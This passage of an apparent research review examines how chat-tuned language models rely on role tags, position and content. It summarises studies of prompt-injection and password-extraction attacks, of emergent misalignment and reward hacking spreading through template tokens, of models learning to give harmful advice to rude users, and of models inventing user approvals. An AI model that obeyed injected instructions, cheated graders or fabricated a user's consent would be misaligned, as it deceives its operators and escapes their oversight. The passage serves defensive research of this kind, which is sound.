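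An operator who sets a rule can also lift it, so a model that distinguishes roles should refuse less often when the sentence is in the system message. The original model refused every time when the sentence came from the user and 74 percent of the time when it came from the system. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8 percent of the time for the user and 99.2 percent for the system. The training had taught the model to resist the sentence almost regardless of who wrote it.

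For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models on harmless examples and tested them on attacks. They wrote about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions, and each user message could be read as either a request or material for the task. In one example, the system instruction is to classify questions as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The right answer is "Hypothetical", because the model should classify the question, not answer it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples with a LoRA adapter and repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B.

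In the test, the system message tells the model to check passwords, and the user tries to extract the system message or gain access without the password. The attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the Llama model resisted.

| Attack | Original model | First training set | First set plus swapped examples | First set with changed position numbers |
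|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf, "ignore" instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

The first training set alone helped a lot, and a developer who tested only on Gandalf might have concluded that the model had learned to separate roles.

### Kind of task and distance from the start

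The failures suggested otherwise. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and output it if it was correct. The model output the phrase, although the system message said to grant access only for the right password. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given in system messages during training, so the model may have mistaken the request for a system instruction.

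To test this, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples and left the tags in place. A model that relies on the tags should then follow the other instruction. The model's answers stayed largely the same, though the study gives no figure for this. The gains in the table's fourth column came from adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that followed whichever instruction was in the system message.

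The retrained model also began to obey the user when Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the instruction. In a simplified attack, the user tried to make the model begin its reply with a particular word, such as "apple", when the system message allowed only yes or no. The model resisted every time without the extra sentences and less than half the time with them.

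Adding sentences to a prompt changes its meaning as well as the distance between its parts. To test the effect of distance alone, Wang and colleagues first inserted only blank lines, then changed only the position numbers, which encode where each token is in the text. In both cases, the farther the password instruction was from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Because changing the position numbers leaves every word and tag as it was, this is good evidence that the model had used distance from the start as a cue for the system's role.

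Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary tags are too weak a signal because raw training text contains few of them, while models have strong mechanisms for marking the first tokens of any text. This explanation is untested, but it fits the finding that training the tags' representations along with the adapter hardly helped. The two Tensor Trust scores went from 33 to 35 percent and from 33 to 32 percent.

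### The position-number repair

Their remedy leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the system message ends at position 8 and the gap is 512, the user's role tag gets position 521 instead of 9. Positions still run in order within each message, so the model can process both normally, but every token of the user's text is now numbered far from the system message.

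On the first training set, the gap nearly doubled the Llama model's resistance to Tensor Trust extraction but slightly lowered its resistance to one Gandalf attack. Gemma's resistance rose from 70 to 92 percent on one Tensor Trust attack and from 37 to 50 percent on the other, and was already near 100 percent on Gandalf. The gap did little harm to ordinary use. When users supplied real or mistaken passwords without any tricks, the Llama model's accuracy was 98 percent without the gap and 96 or 97 percent with it, depending on the size of the gap.

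Swapped examples did at least as well as the gap on all four attacks in the table, so better data was the more effective single change. When swapped examples were included, models trained with the gap beat the alternatives in both families. One alternative was a training set with general sentences inserted before the instruction.

The gap gives the model a clearer positional cue rather than teaching it to read the tag. That may be enough for one system message and one user message. Wang and colleagues did not test it on agent conversations, which can alternate between user, assistant and tool for hundreds of turns and would require choosing a gap size for each change of speaker.

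### Behaviour carried by template tokens

Because template tokens are the same in every training example, fine-tuning can also attach a new behaviour to them. The piggyback hypothesis uses this to explain emergent misalignment. If training on bad medical advice attaches a harmful tendency to the template tokens, the model will also show that tendency in a conversation about history, because the same tokens appear there.

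Loos and Eberle (2026) describe the main test of this hypothesis in *KV-Cache Patching*. For each token it reads, a model stores keys and values, which are numbers it uses to process later tokens. Researchers replaced a misaligned model's stored numbers for everything before the user's question with the original model's, and its answers became harmless again. The same replacement restored long answers in a model trained to be terse. Adding a penalty during training to keep the numbers at template positions close to the original model's reduced the unwanted spread of the trained behavior.

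Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of four to eight billion parameters on twelve tasks, using LoRA adapters and computing the loss only on the answers. They then had each original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's key-value cache for the prompt, and vice versa. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache, so the swap shows how much of a behaviour comes from a change in how the model processes the prompt.

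Some fine-tuned behaviours transferred almost entirely to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's store. When the original Qwen2.5-7B answered English questions over the store of a copy trained to answer everything in German, 78 to 97 percent of its answers were in German, depending on the learning rate used to train the copy. When the copy used the original's store instead, the German disappeared at the standard learning rate. Misalignment from training on bad medical advice also transferred. It appeared in 7.2 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's, but in 4.8 percent of the original's when it used the fine-tuned store for both the prompt and the growing answer. Skills did not transfer in the same way, and the original model could not extract records in the required format at all when using the fine-tuned store.

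Loos and Eberle extended the borrowed store one token at a time and found that most of the change came from a few positions, which held the same tokens in every training example. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-4B, which had no system message. They scored its answers from 0 (like the original model) to 1 (like the fine-tuned one). For habits and attitudes, borrowing everything up to the end of the user's question gave scores of only 0.02 to 0.17. Almost all the remaining change came from also borrowing nine template tokens between the question and the answer, which include the assistant's role tag.

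Training more aggressively weakens this pattern. At ten times the standard learning rate, 64 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were still in German over the original store, and training all the weights at the standard rate gave a similar figure. Behaviour trained in either way depends less on how the model processes the template, so a penalty on template positions would probably contain it less well.

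### Keeping a behaviour in its context

A developer may want a behaviour to appear only in one setting, such as a retailer's support desk. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a fine-tuned behaviour stays within such a setting. They trained two models on each of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, under each of fifteen system messages, which made 120 models in all. For each one, they subtracted the behaviour's average rate under other system messages from its rate under the training message. A large difference means the behaviour was largely confined to the training message.

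The system message "You are a helpful assistant" let behaviours spread widely, while some more distinctive messages contained them. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict the spread before training by measuring how far each system message moved the network's activations from their values with no added system message. Behaviours tended to spread less when this distance was greater (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). They read this as evidence of a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every context.

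They also replaced the fine-tuned models' activations with those of the original model, one layer at a time. Behaviours that stayed in their context depended more on the tokens of the system message and the user's tag, while behaviours that spread depended more on the assistant's tag. This makes sense because every conversation contains an assistant's tag, but few contain a particular system message.

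The piggyback tests changed the tokens before the question, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that spreading behaviours depend most on the assistant's tag, which comes after it. Both results can be true, because the network's computation at that tag uses what it stored for all the earlier tokens, so replacing those tokens changes that computation too.

Their remedy, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss:

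$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss under the training system message. The second measures how much the trained model $f_\theta$ differs from the frozen original $f_0$ on prompts $x$ in the default context $s_0$, which has no added system message. The model can thus learn the behaviour under the training system message while the penalty limits how much it changes in the default context.

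| Model and behaviour | Training message: without penalty | Training message: with penalty | Other messages: without penalty | Other messages: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

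The penalty applied only in the default context, but it also reduced the unwanted behavior in contexts not used in training. It worked least well on Llama's reward hacking, which still appeared in about a quarter of cases in other contexts.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems, using a grader the model could cheat. A version of the penalty cut cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under all four system messages they tested. With the penalty, accuracy under the training message was 44.2 percent, compared with 45.4 percent without it and 38.0 percent before training.

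Earlier training can weaken this containment. Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins in the default context, then trained it to flatter users under other system messages. The earlier training reduced the gap in flattery between the training message and the others from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A company that fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model may therefore see the new behavior spread more than its own data would suggest.

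None of these experiments counted role errors. But writing in an agent's format and answering as a character in the user's story are habits of the same general kind as answering in German, so a developer could test both remedies on them.

### The same claim under different tags

A model that has learned shortcuts may still respond strongly to a tag. *The Self-Correction Illusion* plants a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and keeps only the problems where the model continues without correcting it. It then asks the model to check its reasoning, either with no other message or after an exact copy of the wrong claim, presented as a user's message, a tool's result or a memory block in a system message. A second model judges whether the reply explicitly identifies the claim as wrong.

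| Where the claim appears (maths problems) | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's own reasoning | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| Also in a tool's result | 43.3% | 3.3% |
| Also in a system memory block | 70.0% | 86.7% |

At least one outside label produced a significant increase in ten of the twelve model-subject combinations, though each had only 30 problems. Repetition doesn't explain the increase, because a second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its rate to only 23.3 percent.

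The effect of the role is harder to separate from the effect of the wording. Plain brackets around the claim, with no role attached, raised Qwen's rate to 33.3 percent. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" gave 30.0 percent, no higher than the brackets, so much of the memory block's advantage over the brackets came from the word "memory". The user's message adds no such word, so the large increase for Llama there is better evidence that the role itself matters.

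The label also affected whether the models mentioned the planted error more than whether they reached the right final answer. When given only the request to check, Qwen answered correctly in 76.7 percent of cases and Llama in 70.0 percent, usually without mentioning the error. No label significantly changed either accuracy rate. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge a risky action more leniently in an assistant's turn than in a user's, mainly when they generated the action themselves.

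### Whose word counts

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed differences in content almost completely. In their conversations, the user might say that a chair is green and the assistant that it is yellow, and the user then asks for the chair's colour. Neither answer is more plausible than the other, and each participant has the last word equally often. If $N_u$ answers match the user and $N_a$ match the assistant, the bias is

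$$b = \frac{N_u - N_a}{N_u + N_a}$$

which runs from −1 (always the assistant) to 1 (always the user).

Across 52 models, most instruction-tuned models favoured the user, while base models and reasoning models were close to neutral. Llama-3.1-8B gave the user's colour 53.5 percent of the time before chat training and 97.4 percent after it. Pan and colleagues inspected 100 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, and in 88 of them the model ended up looking for the most recent statement, regardless of who had made it. Averages can hide large differences between tasks. For example, GPT-5 followed the user on 85.4 percent of the colour questions but only 40.6 percent of questions about the values of letters.

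To find the cause of the bias towards the user, they fine-tuned two open models on standard datasets. DPO on human preferences increased the bias, and SFT on worked reasoning reduced it. Both the training method and the data differed, so this comparison can't show which was responsible.

Their next experiment is more informative, since it used DPO throughout. They trained some models on the toy conversations to always prefer the assistant's statement, and others to always prefer the user's. A few hundred steps were enough to shift the bias in either direction. Training on letters and numbers also changed answers about coloured objects, and the new bias carried over to long debates about philosophy and public policy. Scores on tests of maths, instruction following and general knowledge hardly changed. So a very narrow dataset can change how much a model relies on whatever appears under a participant's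 tag, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal it.

### Why a strong cue can fail as a boundary

Wang and colleagues found that a model largely ignored the tags, while Pan and colleagues found that the tags decided most answers. The results differ because, in Wang and colleagues' training data, the kind of task and the distance from the start identified the role just as well as the tag did, and the model relied on those. In Pan and colleagues' conversations, content and order didn't help, so the role was the only consistent difference between the two statements.

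A simple calculation shows how both can be true of one model. Suppose the model adds up its evidence that a passage is an instruction, so that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = t + c$$

where $p$ is the probability that it follows the passage, $t$ is the evidence from the tag and $c$ the evidence from the content. Let $t$ be 2 for the system's tag and −2 for the user's, and let $c$ be 3 for a passage that reads like a command and 0 for a neutral one. Changing the tag on a neutral passage raises $p$ from 12 to 88 percent, which any experiment would report as a large effect. But a command in the user's message still has a total of 1, and the model follows it 73 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real networks need not add evidence so neatly. A reliable boundary would need a tag that outweighs any content and any position.

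Ordinary words can also compete with tags. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), the model gave a supplied claim as its answer 93.8 percent of the time when the claim followed the label "Instruction", 70.8 percent after "Reference" and 13.0 percent after "Example". *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compares an operator's instruction in a real system message with the same text, plainly labelled, in a user's message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the instruction worked less well in the real system message in every model tested. This may be because the system message also contained the tool definitions, since the disadvantage disappeared in formatting tasks without tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) also finds, from measurements inside networks, that style outweighs tags.

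### When a fine-tuned model might speak out of turn

These studies mostly measure how models interpret their input, so any conclusion about the text they generate is an inference. *As a Language Model* (2026) is a rare exception. It compares models with and without the chat template and finds that the template changes how they refer to themselves. This change of voice is closer to a role error than a wrong password check is, but it doesn't show a model taking the user's turn.

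If a fine-tuned model uses the same cues to decide whose words come next, each cue predicts errors in different conversations.

| Cue the model relies on | When it should speak in the wrong role | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | When the user's message reads like an assistant's | Exchange typical user and assistant texts and keep the tags |
| Position | When the conversation is much longer than the training examples | Add neutral text early on and keep the last exchange the same |
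| A habit attached to the assistant's tag | On unrelated topics too, with every tag correct | Replace the stored numbers at the template tokens with the original model's |
| The tag as a sign of the speaker | When the scaffold omits the tag or uses the wrong one | Correct the tag and run the conversation again |

Suppose a customer pastes into the chat an email from the retailer saying that her parcel left the warehouse on Monday. In the training transcripts, the assistant always wrote sentences like that, and the customer spoke next. A model that relies on content might therefore continue with a customer's complaint, even though the prompt ends with the assistant's tag, whereas one that relies on the tag would reply as the retailer.

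Dwyer's readers told him that invented messages tend to appear near the context limit, which weakly supports the prediction about position. But long conversations also contain more notices, tool results and changes of speaker, and the assistants they used had broad rather than narrow training.

The model that answered as the user's sister did so with the tags in place, which is consistent with a habit attached to the assistant's tag. If such a habit is the cause, the same voice should also appear in answers to questions unrelated to a quarrel. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not report how many answers did this, so a few hundred everyday questions put to the model from before the corrective round would help test the explanation.

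User-assistant bias probably has little to do with why a model starts writing as the user, but it could affect how the model treats what it wrote. If a scaffold passes an invented approval back under the user's tag, a model with a strong bias towards the user will tend to trust it over its own earlier doubts. If the approval stays in the assistant's turn after a plain "Human:", the tag marks it as the assistant's text while the word marks it as the user's. A researcher could test the same invented approval in each position and count how often the model acts on it.

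## Experiments on whether training the assistant's turns changes other roles

Chat training usually puts no loss on the user's words, so a model could acquire an assistant's preferences and still predict users' words as neutrally as it did before. Researchers have tested this by stopping a conversation partway through a user's message and measuring the model's predictions for the next words.

### A fair coin in the user's message

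Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's task. In one, heads means the assistant will work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means it will write a program that calculates the most harmful way to poison a city's water supply. The message stops after the flip, just before the result. The next word is still part of the user's turn, and nothing in the message makes heads or tails more likely.

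Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued this message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such messages, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task the assistant prefers. Its base model typically stayed around 50 percent.

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models from three families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks make 100 pairs, and each pair appears in four versions, giving 400 messages. The versions vary which task comes first and which goes with heads, so that preferences unrelated to harm cancel out. For example, a model that always gave heads 70 percent would put 70 percent on the harmless task in half of the messages and 30 percent in the other half, which averages to 50 percent.

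Nguyen scales the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to 1. The score, $b$, is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so

$$P(\text{harmless}) = \frac{1 + b}{2}$$

A score of 0 means the model put 50 percent probability on the harmless outcome. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model scored +0.662, meaning it put 83 percent on that outcome.

| Chat model | Bias | Probability of the harmless outcome |
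|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |

Base models showed almost no bias at any size, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Among chat models, the bias generally grew with size within a family, though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored slightly below the 14-billion one. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B was the clear exception, leaning slightly towards the harmful task. Nguyen reproduced this result but could not explain it.

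The role tags do not seem to cause the bias. Nguyen tested every chat model both with its own template, leaving the user's turn open, and on plain text. Neither format gave consistently larger scores. But the plain text still opens with "Human:", so a model could recognise it as a conversation with an assistant.

Nguyen also asked six of the chat models, as the assistant, which task in each pair they would rather perform. They chose the harmless task in all 1,200 comparisons, so Nguyen measured how strongly they preferred it. The more strongly a model rejected a harmful task as the assistant, the more that task tended to bias the user's coin flip (a correlation of 0.62 with the six models pooled). The correlation was positive in every model, but with only ten harmful tasks, it was statistically significant in only two of the models.

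This suggests that the bias follows the assistant's preferences, but how harmful the tasks are could also explain both measures. Chat training may make any text that leads towards nerve agents less likely, whoever is speaking. Testing pairs of harmless tasks would avoid this problem, since an assistant can still prefer one to the other.

### The stage at which the bias appears

OLMo 3, a family of open models, includes a saved copy from each stage of training. This let Nguyen follow the bias from the base model through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

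In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, SFT left the bias almost unchanged. The score rose from about +0.10 in the base model to +0.40 after DPO, or from 55 to 70 percent on the harmless outcome. Reinforcement learning did not increase the bias further on plain text, but it did when the message was inside the chat template. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but its score stayed close to the base model's throughout.

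DPO alone is therefore not enough to produce the bias. Nguyen suggests that the two models differ because of their preference data. The Instruct model learns how an assistant should behave from pairs of ranked chat answers. The pairs for the Think model contrast a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, so it mostly learns to reason well. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other training data.

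Nguyen did not ask the OLMo models which tasks they prefer as the assistant, so it's unclear whether the Think model has a preference that doesn't affect the user's turn or has little preference to begin with. The same question applies to the Instruct model after SFT. If it already prefers harmless tasks as the assistant at that stage, then a model can have this preference and still treat the user's coin as fair.

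### Narrow training on bad advice

Nguyen then tested whether narrow fine-tuning changes the bias, using LoRA adapters that other researchers had released for studying emergent misalignment. Each adapter was trained on bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, or risky financial advice. The users in these datasets make ordinary, harmless requests, and the training changes only how the assistant answers them.

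| Model | Adapter | Bias | Probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | +0.078 | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sports | −0.14 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | −0.17 | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | +0.623 | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sports | +0.111 | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Finance | +0.108 | 55.4% |

The Qwen baseline here is slightly lower than the +0.662 that Nguyen reports elsewhere. Adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, removed about half of this model's bias. They also differed from the adapters in the table in other settings, so rank may not explain the smaller reduction. The bias fell only modestly in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

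The Llama results are the most informative. With the sports and finance adapters, the bias went past zero, and the model came to expect the coin to choose the harmful task. If fine-tuning only weakened the effects of chat training, the bias should instead have fallen towards the base model's value, which is near zero. Nguyen's explanation is that the assistant now prefers harmful tasks and that this preference affects the prediction of the user's words. But only the original chat models were asked the preference question, so nobody has checked whether the retrained assistants prefer harmful tasks.

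In the Qwen models the bias fell but stayed positive, so a general weakening from fine-tuning could account for the drop. Adapters trained on good advice about the same subjects would show how much of the drop this explains. Domingues and colleagues used such controls in their work on emergent misalignment, but Nguyen reports none.

Nguyen considers whether the training data taught the models something about users, even though no user token counted in the loss, and finds that the effect is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so a model that learned about users from those requests should expect more harmful ones. The adapters are also evidence against this explanation, since their harmless requests should have raised the bias if they had taught the models that users are harmless.

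The coin-flip messages are artificial, and all 400 reuse the same twenty tasks. Nguyen's error estimates account for that repetition, but they can't show whether the bias also appears in real users' messages.

### Whole messages under the user's tag

The coin flip measures one word of a user's message, while Shekkizhar and colleagues' test has the model write the whole message, which shows what it writes instead when it fails to write as the user. The failures differ by model family. Qwen3.5 models copied the original question in 78.5 percent of cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer in 70.2 percent, and GLM-4.7 most often continued planning as the assistant (43.0 percent).

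When gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 write the user's turn, they often produce the assistant's own text or follow its habits. Copying the user's question is a different failure, because those words came from the user. The same kind of chat training can evidently affect the user's turn in different ways.

To see whether training could change these results, Shekkizhar and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to collaborate better over several turns. They expanded 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 examples of roughly five turns each. They trained one copy on these examples by SFT, with the loss only on the assistant's turns. They trained another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for how well whole conversations went. Neither copy was trained to write as the user.

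The table shows how often each copy wrote a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacts to something specific in the conversation. The model reacted to its own answers on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and on a set of hard science questions. The other two datasets supplied existing conversations with the last user message removed.

| Dataset | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
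|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Hard science questions | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Coval (general conversations) | 19.4% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |

Training on the assistant's turns clearly changed what the model wrote as the user, including on subjects far from the maths problems. What the model learned is less clear. SFT may have made an existing ability more prominent, since the original model already wrote genuine follow-ups on 21.7 percent of the IFBench prompts when sampled more randomly.

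The SFT copy also lost about a third of its accuracy in maths, which Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute to forgetting or overfitting. Forgetting could also have made the model less likely to copy the question and so more likely to give other replies. It can't explain everything, because reinforcement learning also raised the follow-up rate, though by much less, without harming accuracy. A third copy, trained on the same problems in single-turn conversations, would show whether the users' messages in the training text made the difference.

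### Recognising its own text

A further experiment asks whether a model treats its own writing differently from other text, and whether this depends on the role tag. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads. Their measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is divided equally between two tokens.

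Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 questions, written by itself and by four other chat models. The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without a template. In all three cases, the model's entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. The base model showed almost no difference. When each of the five chat models took a turn as the reader, it had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's text was not simply the easiest to predict. The effect was absent in models of about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

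Asvin G. and Lindsey then followed the effect through the training stages of OLMo-3 32B. The base model did not show it. After SFT, the model was more certain when reading its own text only in the assistant's turn, and was less certain when the same text appeared in the user's turn or without a template. DPO extended the effect to all three settings, and reinforcement learning made it larger.

"Recognition" may be too strong a word for a model's lower entropy on its own text. That text consists largely of tokens to which the model assigned high probability, and even base models become more certain after a run of likely tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that chat training could amplify this effect, because greater confidence produces more likely tokens, which increase confidence further, but they do not claim to have a full explanation. Llama often answered correctly when asked whether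 researchers had written the opening of its reply, but it appears to do this by a different mechanism. A model with lower entropy on its own text could therefore still make attribution errors.

Nguyen notes that the recognition effect spreads beyond the assistant's turn at the same training stage where the coin-flip bias appears. This hints at a shared cause, but the two results may come from different training pipelines. Nguyen's biased model was OLMo 3.1 Instruct, while Asvin G. and Lindsey call theirs OLMo-3 and don't say whether it was an Instruct or a Think model. If they used the Think model, DPO spread the recognition effect beyond the assistant's turn in the same pipeline where the user's coin stayed fair. The two effects would then have different causes, even though they appear at the same stage.

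### Traits that pass from human characters to the assistant

The experiments so far concern the influence of the assistant's turns on the user's. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines a related influence, that of human characters in stories on the assistant. It fine-tunes GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on conversations in which the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one, with the loss computed only on the story. In the stories, one person usually helps another, so the assistant's turn contains the words of both the helper and the person seeking help.

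In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories. Only 100 of them included a helper who began to give subtly harmful advice after the person they were helping insulted them. Another model then played a user asking the trained model for everyday advice. The trained model never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16 percent of conversations when the user became rude, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained only on harmless stories.

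The assistant also picked up characters' preferences, even when no character stated them. In one set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, and their body language suggested they enjoyed the work. In another set, their body language suggested they disliked it. When Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time after the first set, 16 percent after the second, and 43 percent after neutral stories.

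To find out which characters influence the assistant most, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks. For example, when told not to do something, helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the quirks exchanged, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10 percent. When a system message asked for a dismissive assistant, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one, so the models had learned both quirks and the active persona affected which one appeared.

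University affiliation had a similar effect. Characters with a cup or sweatshirt from an elite university passed on their quirk at a rate of 49.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent when the university was less prestigious. The researchers filled in the university's name only after writing each story, so the two groups of characters were otherwise alike.

The comparison most relevant to roles is between polite helpers and polite help-seekers. A help-seeker plays the same role in a story as a user does in a chat, yet the assistant adopted the help-seeker's quirk about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the helper's. A difference in role evidently reduces adoption of the quirk much less than a difference in manner does.

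The assistant picked up the characters' traits but seldom spoke in their voices. It still described itself as an AI and worked the quirk into its answers. In rare cases it switched to story prose, which would be a format error and perhaps a speaker error, but the researchers removed these responses before scoring. PlurPO's model, by contrast, spoke as the user's sister. This may be because a story marks each speaker with quotation marks and names, whereas the stakeholders' answers in PlurPO's data addressed the user directly. Rewriting the stories as first-person replies would be an easy way to test this explanation.

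*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate Marks and colleagues' account, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is. A story about Marco and Mai isn't direct evidence about the Assistant, and talking about bees isn't typical of any familiar type of person. The paper proposes instead that the model learns to continue certain internal states in certain ways. If a chat with a helpful assistant puts the network in a state similar to the one produced by a story with a helpful human, the learned continuation appears in both. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans.

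These experiments used synthetic stories, which ordinary training data would dilute. Simple triggered behaviours persisted when general chat data was mixed in, but the difference between kinds of character was much smaller in a base model trained on a mixture resembling ordinary pretraining text.

### Persona leakage or a biased predictor

Nguyen gives two interpretations of the coin-flip result. In the first, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage, the assistant is still a character simulated by a mostly neutral predictor, but its traits also affect the model's predictions of other speakers. In the second, training gives the predictor itself a preference for some outcomes, and the character can no longer be separated from the network that simulates it.

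Some observations by Marks and colleagues count against a thorough change in the predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a programming notebook and completed the file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model would. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues think both readings can accommodate such cases.

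Evidence from other personas is also mixed. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal signal of the assistant's preferences that also predicts and controls the choices of other personas, including an evil one. The paper reports no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all personas, though a strongly biased predictor might be expected to have one.

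The OLMo results fit the second reading slightly better, because DPO rewards a model for preferring some answers to others, while SFT still trains it to predict text. But these models went through DPO after SFT, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of the order. The adapter results don't distinguish between the two readings either, because the user's coin would shift whether a character with changed preferences leaked into the user's turn or training changed the preferences of the whole predictor.

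A better test would look for cases where the readings disagree.

| Test | If the assistant's persona leaks | If the predictor is biased |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip between two strangers, with no assistant involved | Little or no bias, unless the persona leaks into all text | The same bias as in a user's message |
| A system message that gives the assistant new preferences | The bias follows the new preferences | The bias keeps its old direction |
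| Training that gives the model a new character | The bias follows the new character | The bias follows it only if the training also changes the predictor |

Nguyen proposes the first and last of these experiments, but neither is conclusive alone. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that leakage might affect everything a model writes. If it does, a coin flip between strangers would be biased under both interpretations, so the bias would not distinguish them. Training a new character changes the model's weights, so it may also change the predictor.

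Changing the preferences through a system message is the most informative of the three because it leaves the weights unchanged. Two harmless tasks, such as the spreadsheet and comforting tasks from *Story Imprinting*, would suit this test better than an evil assistant, since a model might expect a story about an evil assistant to turn out badly, including its coin flips. A researcher would first confirm that the model's preference as the assistant has reversed, then check whether the user's coin flips reverse too. If the user's flips still favour the task that the model preferred without the system message, the preference lies in the predictor.

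### From predicting the user to speaking as the user

In all these tests the researcher opens the user's turn, so continuing it is correct. A model that predicts the user's coin will land on heads has therefore not made a speaker error.

If a model starts an invented user message in a fraction $r$ of its turns, and a fraction $a$ of those messages approve what the assistant has proposed, then invented approvals occur in $r \times a$ of all turns. The coin flip is relevant to something like $a$, since a model that expects users to want what the assistant prefers would probably invent agreeable users. As an illustration, if $r$ is one in a thousand, a rise in $a$ from 50 to 83 percent would increase invented approvals from 0.5 to 0.83 per thousand turns, without making speaker errors as a whole more frequent. Invented approvals would still be rare because $r$ is small, so a fault that raises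 $r$, such as an untrained end-of-turn token, could increase them far more.

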